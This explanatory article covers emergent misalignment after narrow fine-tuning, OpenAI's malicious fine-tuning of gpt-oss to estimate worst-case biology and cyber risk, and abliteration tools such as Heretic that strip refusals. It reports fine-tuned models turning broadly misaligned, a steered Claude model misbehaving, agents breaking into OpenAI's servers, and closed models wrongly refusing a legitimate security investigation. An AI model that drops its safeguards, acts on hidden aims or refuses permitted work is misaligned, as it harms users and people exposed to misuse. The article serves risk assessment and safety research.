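The feature also gave an early warning, becoming noticeably more active when only 5 per cent of the training data was incorrect and misalignment scores were still zero. The scores rose only when about 25 per cent of the data was incorrect for health advice, and 75 per cent for code. A rise in the feature's activity before any bad behaviour appears might mean that the model already has a tendency the questions missed, or only that it has changed in a way that has not yet produced one.

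Other work supports the idea that the features behind misalignment exist before fine-tuning. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar changes in four open-weight models. Steering single features produced misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time in aligned models. The team also searched a million web documents for text linked to those features and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

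*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts the relevant directions before any misaligned model exists, so they can't be a by-product of misalignment training, as they could be in studies that compare a model before and after the fine-tune. It also compares them with an equal number of random directions. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that hidden states from before the fine-tune could predict how well aligned a model's answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

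But a model can represent a villain without tending to act like one, and steering can exploit that representation even in a well-behaved model. These studies make it likely that fine-tuning strengthens something already in the model, though they don't show that safety training had been suppressing it.

One of Wang and colleagues' controls suggests that safety training had not been hiding the misalignment. They also fine-tuned a "helpful-only" GPT-4o, which OpenAI had not trained to refuse harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, this model scored 7 per cent on the misalignment questions because of problems in a few narrow areas, but it wasn't broadly misaligned. After fine-tuning on incorrect advice, it became about as misaligned as the fine-tuned version of the safety-trained model. If fine-tuning had merely removed the effects of safety training, the helpful-only model should have been broadly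 misaligned from the start. The broad misalignment therefore seems to be new, even though it draws on older representations.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) explores a different account, in which fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct and stable. Some of OpenAI's results fit this account, since GPT-4o became slightly incoherent and misaligned after five to ten steps of training on harmless human-written text. A tester who used such a benign fine-tune to look for hidden misalignment could therefore cause the misalignment they find.

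The speed of recovery is evidence that the damage was not severe. Starting from the model trained on insecure code, Wang and colleagues ran 35 training steps on either secure code or correct health advice, with four examples per step. Visible misalignment fell to 0.1 per cent with the code and 0.5 per cent with the health advice. But the model retrained on health advice was more likely to keep writing insecure code, the behaviour that had caused the misalignment.

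### Telling suppressed from induced misalignment

A clear test would need two copies of the same model. Researchers would plant a specific, unusual aim in one copy, such as secretly favouring one supplier, and leave it out of the other. Both would go through the same safety training until neither showed the aim. The researchers would then apply the same attack to both, with nothing in it that hinted at the supplier. If $B$ is how often a model favours the supplier, the part that the attack revealed is

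$$\Delta_{\text{revealed}} = \big(B_{\text{planted}}^{\text{after}}-B_{\text{planted}}^{\text{before}}\big)-\big(B_{\text{control}}^{\text{after}}-B_{\text{control}}^{\text{before}}\big).$$

Suppose an attack raises the rate of the planted behaviour from 0 to 30 per cent in the copy where it was planted, and from 0 to 2 per cent in the control. The attack has revealed 28 points of suppressed behaviour. If both copies also start recommending crimes 20 per cent of the time, the attack induced that behaviour. Because one attack can both reveal suppressed behaviour and induce new behaviour, a single misalignment score would mix the two. Subtracting the control's rise serves the same purpose as subtracting an honest model's gain in a test for sandbagging.

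None of the studies above reports this whole comparison. The sleeper agents and hidden-objective audit studies planted aims, but they mainly tested whether training removed the aim and whether auditors found it. Hua and colleagues planted a harmless habit, not a motive. The helpful-only GPT-4o is the closest control for emergent misalignment, and its results suggest that fine-tuning induces the misalignment. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* proposes a further control that would preserve the model's handling of other characters during harmful fine-tuning, to test whether the assistant can become harmful even when that handling doesn't collapse.

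Nobody has a copy of a released model that is known to lack the suspected aim. But the developer has earlier versions, and can check whether an attack on the final model brings back behavior that an earlier version showed without an attack. Sonnet 4.5 partly fits this pattern, since an earlier version occasionally misbehaved without steering and the final version misbehaved only when steered. The evidence that training suppressed the misbehavior would be much stronger if both versions took the same actions in the same scenarios.

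## OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss before release

A developer about to publish a model's weights mainly needs to know how dangerous a capable attacker could make the model. Whether an attack reveals bad behaviour or creates it matters less, because anyone who downloads the model can do either. In 2025, OpenAI tried to estimate this danger before it released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model with about 117 billion weights. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained copies of the model to be as dangerous as it could make them. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

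Developers of earlier open models, including Gemma and Llama 3, had estimated possible harm by reporting how often the model refused unsafe prompts. Those refusal rates apply only to the released version, which an attacker can change.

### The assumed attacker

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical skill, strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the means to collect specialist data, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker couldn't train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but could train an existing one much further. To simulate this attacker, the team used the same software OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models.

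One aim was to remove refusals, so OpenAI added a round of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. This brought the refusal rate close to 0 per cent without reducing the model's ability on general tests. OpenAI also makes "helpful-only" versions like this one of its closed models for testing.

The other aim was to make the model better at biology and at attacking computer systems. The team trained it on specialist problems while it practised using a web browser or a computer terminal. They left out AI self-improvement, the third danger OpenAI tracks, because gpt-oss was far from a worrying level of ability and a short fine-tune was unlikely to change that.

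OpenAI's policy on severe risks sets a threshold called High. A model reaches it in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere. OpenAI had already judged o3, one of its closed reasoning models, to be below High in both biology and cybersecurity. If the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored below o3, it was presumably below High too, provided the tests measured the abilities that matter.

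### Biology results

The table compares the biology version with human experts, o3 and three rival open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking).

| Test | Expert benchmark | Reached it? | Against o3 | Against rival open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory know-how, multiple choice | 80% | No | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | No | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
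| Long answers on biological threats | 20% | Yes | Lower | Level with all three, within noise |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | No | Lower | Significantly higher |

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) instead shows o3 ahead on the test of unwritten know-how. Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version of gpt-oss, while the card covers the released version, so a one-point difference between the two documents means little.

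The released model scored zero on the long-answer test because it refused every question, while the fine-tuned version scored above the experts. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the loss of refusals and the use of a browser. The model was weakest at finding errors in protocols, and it still scored below the experts after extra training aimed at this task.

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

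The team also tried using more compute on each question by having several copies of the model answer it and taking the most common answer. This did not improve the scores. Voting can correct occasional slips, but it doesn't help when most of the copies get a question wrong.

OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's pretraining data and roughly halved several other biology datasets. It did not halve them for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. If the reduction had made gpt-oss more ignorant, gpt-oss should have done worse than o4-mini on biology once neither model refused, but its scores were in line with its general ability. The team suggests that an attacker may therefore gain little by putting the missing biology back. This inference is weak, because a model can learn a fact from half as many documents and the two models differ in other ways. The team itself lists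 restoring the filtered documents among the untried methods that might have raised the scores. *Deep Ignorance* found a large effect from removing every flagged document.

### Cybersecurity results

For cybersecurity, OpenAI used capture-the-flag problems, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text. It also used five emulated networks, where the model had to carry out a whole attack in several steps. Training on easier problems raised the score on professional-level ones only slightly, within the margin of error, and left it 3 points below o3's. On the emulated networks, every model failed every scenario unless it had hints. (The model card reports that they failed with hints too.)

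There were fewer ways to improve gpt-oss through malicious fine-tuning in cybersecurity than in biology. The original model never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so removing refusals could not improve its results. Browsing also helped little. The model didn't try to browse in 74 per cent of its runs, and found something useful in 4 per cent. Many of its failures came from managing time poorly, using tools badly and giving up too soon, general weaknesses that OpenAI had already tried to train away. Having the model imitate successful solutions and letting it choose among several possible next steps each added no more than four points.

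The model did better with repeated attempts. By extending a fitted curve, the team estimates that it would solve 75 per cent of the professional set if given 367 attempts per problem. Well-resourced attackers might manage that many when searching open-source code for flaws on their own machines, but hundreds of failed attempts against a live system would probably attract attention. Repeated attempts also help only if the attacker can tell which one succeeded. This is usually obvious when someone breaks into a program, but much less so when a model suggests a change to a laboratory procedure.

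### Absolute and marginal risk

OpenAI had to consider two kinds of risk. Absolute risk is how much harm people could do with the model. Marginal risk is how much its release adds to what they could already do with other tools. If $C$ is a model's score on a dangerous task, $M'$ is gpt-oss after the attack, and $R'_j$ is a rival open model after the same attack, then in terms of test scores

$$\text{absolute} = C(M'), \qquad \text{marginal} = C(M') - \max_j C(R'_j).$$

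The team didn't fine-tune the rivals, so they compared the attacked gpt-oss with rivals that nobody had trained for harm:

$$\text{measured} = C(M') - \max_j C(R_j).$$

OpenAI compared gpt-oss after the attack with rival models that had not been attacked, and acknowledges that this underestimates what the rivals could do at worst. The comparison therefore tends to exaggerate the marginal risk of gpt-oss and make the case for release look weaker than it was. Suppose, with invented numbers, that gpt-oss scores 60 after the attack and the best rival scores 57 without one. The measured difference is 3 points. If the same attack would raise the rival to 62, gpt-oss would actually be 2 points behind, and releasing it would add no risk by this measure. Even so, at least one rival came close to gpt-oss on most of the biology tests.

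Wallace and colleagues point out that test scores don't measure how easy a model is to use. The large gpt-oss model fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics card. A model that only equals its rivals on tests could still give more people a dangerous ability if it is cheaper to run or fine-tune.

Marginal risk also depends on when a model is released. OpenAI began by comparing gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through the work, and they were good enough at biology that OpenAI concluded gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do. Releasing the same weights before those two models came out would have added more risk.

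A developer who considered only marginal risk could justify almost any release, as long as each model was only slightly better than the last. If the danger threshold were 20 points above the best open model and each release added 3 points, the seventh would cross it. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend considering absolute risk as well. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) also warn that small increases can add up, in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. They advise developers to review the threshold from time to time.

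On absolute risk, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned gpt-oss did not reach the High level in either subject. This matters more for an open model than for a closed one, because a developer can monitor the use of a closed model that reaches High and ban accounts, but can't do either for weights that people have already downloaded.

### Whether the attacker was too strong or too weak

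OpenAI's attacker was much stronger than a typical misuser. Few people have millions of dollars and a team that understands reinforcement learning, and the High threshold for biology is about novices. But the person who misuses a model needn't be the one who altered it. Tse and colleagues divide potential attackers into ordinary users with ready-made tools, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to a developer's. They point out that a capable team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. A novice could then use a model that someone else had spent millions of dollars altering.

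The attack may have been too weak to show the most that anyone could do with the model. OpenAI's training sets were small and had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and its tools for managing long tasks were basic. OpenAI asked SecureBio, the evaluation organisation METR and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method, and they made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. It didn't fully adopt one of the most urgent recommendations, to pick the best of several attempts throughout the tests, because it expected little further gain.

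Since the attack failed to reach High capability, its weaknesses matter more than its strengths. The failure is reassuring if the attack was stronger than a realistic one, but it proves little if OpenAI missed something. The small gains from several methods suggest that OpenAI had gotten nearly all it could from them. They are weaker evidence about methods that need different data or better tools, because the ones OpenAI tried shared the same limitations.

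### Stripped models in circulation

Removing refusals takes far fewer resources than OpenAI assumed. In May 2026, the Financial Times used Heretic, a tool available on GitHub, to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware. Its article, republished by the Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, reports that altered models answered questions about biological weapons and malware. Heretic's creator told the newspaper that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total. He also said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. These are his own figures, and one person may account for many downloads.

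Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, tested the effect more systematically in October 2026. It gave more than 130 models 627 requests that a terrorist might make and scored each model from 0 to 100 on how consistently it refused, giving more weight to severe subjects. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 as released and about 3 after abliteration, the edit that removes a model's refusal direction. The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that all 13 abliterated models in the test failed.

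Unaltered open models scored about as well as closed ones, so a test of the released version does not show how much safety an open model will lose once people alter it. Abliterated copies of popular models usually appear online within three days of release. In late September 2026, the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than 29,000 repositories of models advertised as uncensored or without safeguards.

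Tech Against Terrorism wants developers to measure and publish how hard it is to remove each model's safeguards. With current defences, that figure would probably be about the same for most models, since removal takes minutes. Buyers would learn less from it than from a test of what the model can do without its safeguards, which is what OpenAI measured.

### Lost refusals and real uplift

Abliteration lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark from 97 to 3 without teaching the model anything about terrorism. Tech Against Terrorism says the score measures whether a model provides what was asked for, not whether anyone could act on the answer. A small model from 2024 and a far more capable one from 2026 would get the same score if they complied equally often, but the newer model could do much more harm.

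OpenAI's experiment allows a partial separation, because it tested the model as released, without refusals, and after training in the dangerous subject. The total change in score is

$$C_{\text{trained}} - C_{\text{released}} = \big(C_{\text{helpful-only}} - C_{\text{released}}\big) + \big(C_{\text{trained}} - C_{\text{helpful-only}}\big).$$

The first bracket is the effect of removing refusals, and the second is the effect of the specialist training and tools. Removing refusals had essentially no effect on the cybersecurity tests, because gpt-oss had never refused there, but it had a large effect on the long biology answers, because the released model had refused everything.

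Neither bracket measures uplift. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* defines uplift as how far a response moves someone towards an outcome they couldn't otherwise have reached, or couldn't have reached as quickly or reliably. Measuring it requires testing people as well as models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes a March 2026 trial in which novices answered biosecurity questions. Those with access to several leading models were about four times as accurate as those with only an internet search. The trial shows uplift on a test, but it doesn't show that the novices could have carried out the work in a laboratory.

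There is still little evidence of real-world harm. Tech Against Terrorism found no sign that terrorist or extremist groups were using the models it tested, apart from one extremist chatbot. LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'* reports that a self-described Nazi made the chatbot by giving a new persona to a model stripped of its safeguards, and charged people to use it.

Hugging Face objects to equating "abliterated" with "harmful", because refusals can also block legitimate work. When OpenAI's agents broke into its servers in July 2026, advanced closed models refused to help it investigate because they mistook the investigation for an attack, so the company used Chinese open-weight models instead. That month, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, published a letter arguing that defenders need open models as capable as the attackers' models. According to CBS News' *Open-weight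 AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that open weights seemed at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop. A full estimate of marginal risk would subtract the benefit to defenders, which OpenAI's tests did not measure.

### How a worst-case estimate ages

The weights of gpt-oss will never change, but the attacks on them can improve. Later attackers can reuse any published method, so the worst harm that people know how to get from the model can only rise. OpenAI's estimate used the best methods it had in the summer of 2025. Since then, attackers have had time to address weaknesses that Wallace and colleagues listed, by collecting better data, building better tools for long tasks, or using a newer model to prepare the training material.

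The marginal risk of gpt-oss, meaning the risk it adds to what is already available, has probably fallen, even though the release can become more dangerous in absolute terms. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K2, now claims that its open model Kimi K3 outperforms some leading closed models on certain tasks. Someone looking for a dangerous open model in late 2026 therefore has less reason to start with gpt-oss.

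Some of the paper's general conclusions became outdated sooner. In 2025, Wallace and colleagues wrote that leading models were well below expert level at attacking computer systems. According to Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, Anthropic had reported by April 2026 that its closed model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities and written working exploits for them without human guidance. An open model with that ability could fail OpenAI's test even without fine-tuning.

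Tse and colleagues recommend repeating the relevant tests whenever a developer changes the training data, training methods, architecture, tools or form of release. Outside developments, such as a new attack or a better browsing tool, can also invalidate old results, so the developer needs to track those too. The developer can't recall published weights, but new results can warn defenders and inform the next release.

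### Tests by later developers

Thinking Machines is the clearest example of an open-weight developer following OpenAI's approach. Before releasing Inkling and Inkling-Small, it fine-tuned them to comply with harmful requests, then tested the fine-tuned models on cybersecurity and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It reports that they gave no new uplift and remained comparable to existing open models. As the company describes it, the fine-tuning removed refusals but didn't add training in the dangerous subjects, so the attack was weaker than OpenAI's, although Thinking Machines also considered whether the models would make existing abilities easier to use.

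Other developers have given less detail. Google told the Financial Times that it puts its open models through rigorous internal safety evaluations, and a person close to Meta said that the company assesses its models' capabilities before release. Neither said whether these tests included harmful fine-tuning. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, first to vetted security partners for testing, and published the weights last. In their joint framework, Z.AI and Concordia AI call worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step for open-weight releases, but they describe the tests of GLM-5.3 only as safety evaluations. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, also advises giving auditors full access to open-weight models, because tests of inputs and outputs can't assess the risk from modifications.

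### The attacker assumed for closed models

Testers of a closed model usually assume that an attacker can get past its refusals but can't retrain its weights. A helpful-only version of the model is a convenient way to simulate this. Wallace and colleagues used a helpful-only o3 to approximate what someone might get from the ordinary model by jailbreaking it or by splitting a harmful request into innocent parts. This approach is cautious, because a real jailbreak may work on only some requests or produce worse answers, but it would understate the risk if somebody stole the weights and trained them further.

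Fine-tuning services fall between these cases. Thinking Machines, which runs one, acknowledges that customers who can train a model can do more harm than those who can only prompt it. But the company keeps the weights, so it can monitor customers and cut off access. A safety test of such a service should simulate an attacker who is limited to the training the provider allows and has to evade its monitoring.

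Company policies rarely describe the attacker in enough detail to choose a test. Zhang compared the published safety policies of 12 developers as of April 2026. OpenAI aims to approximate the high end of what attackers could get from a model, and Microsoft tells testers to allow for the resources available to attackers. Magic, a small AI company, is unusually specific, describing a malicious person with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months to work and $1 million for computing. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no attacker at all for weapons or cyber risks. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have mostly published nothing of this kind, although their models are the most exposed once released.

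According to Zhang, governments have so far mainly required transparency about these risks, as in California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act, and have seldom prescribed technical measures. Developers therefore largely choose how strong an attacker to test against, and small details of that choice can decide the result. Zhang asks, for example, whether a test should allow five attempts at each task or 100. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of completing a task on each independent attempt, an attacker has a 5 per cent chance of at least one success in five attempts and a 63 per cent chance in 100.
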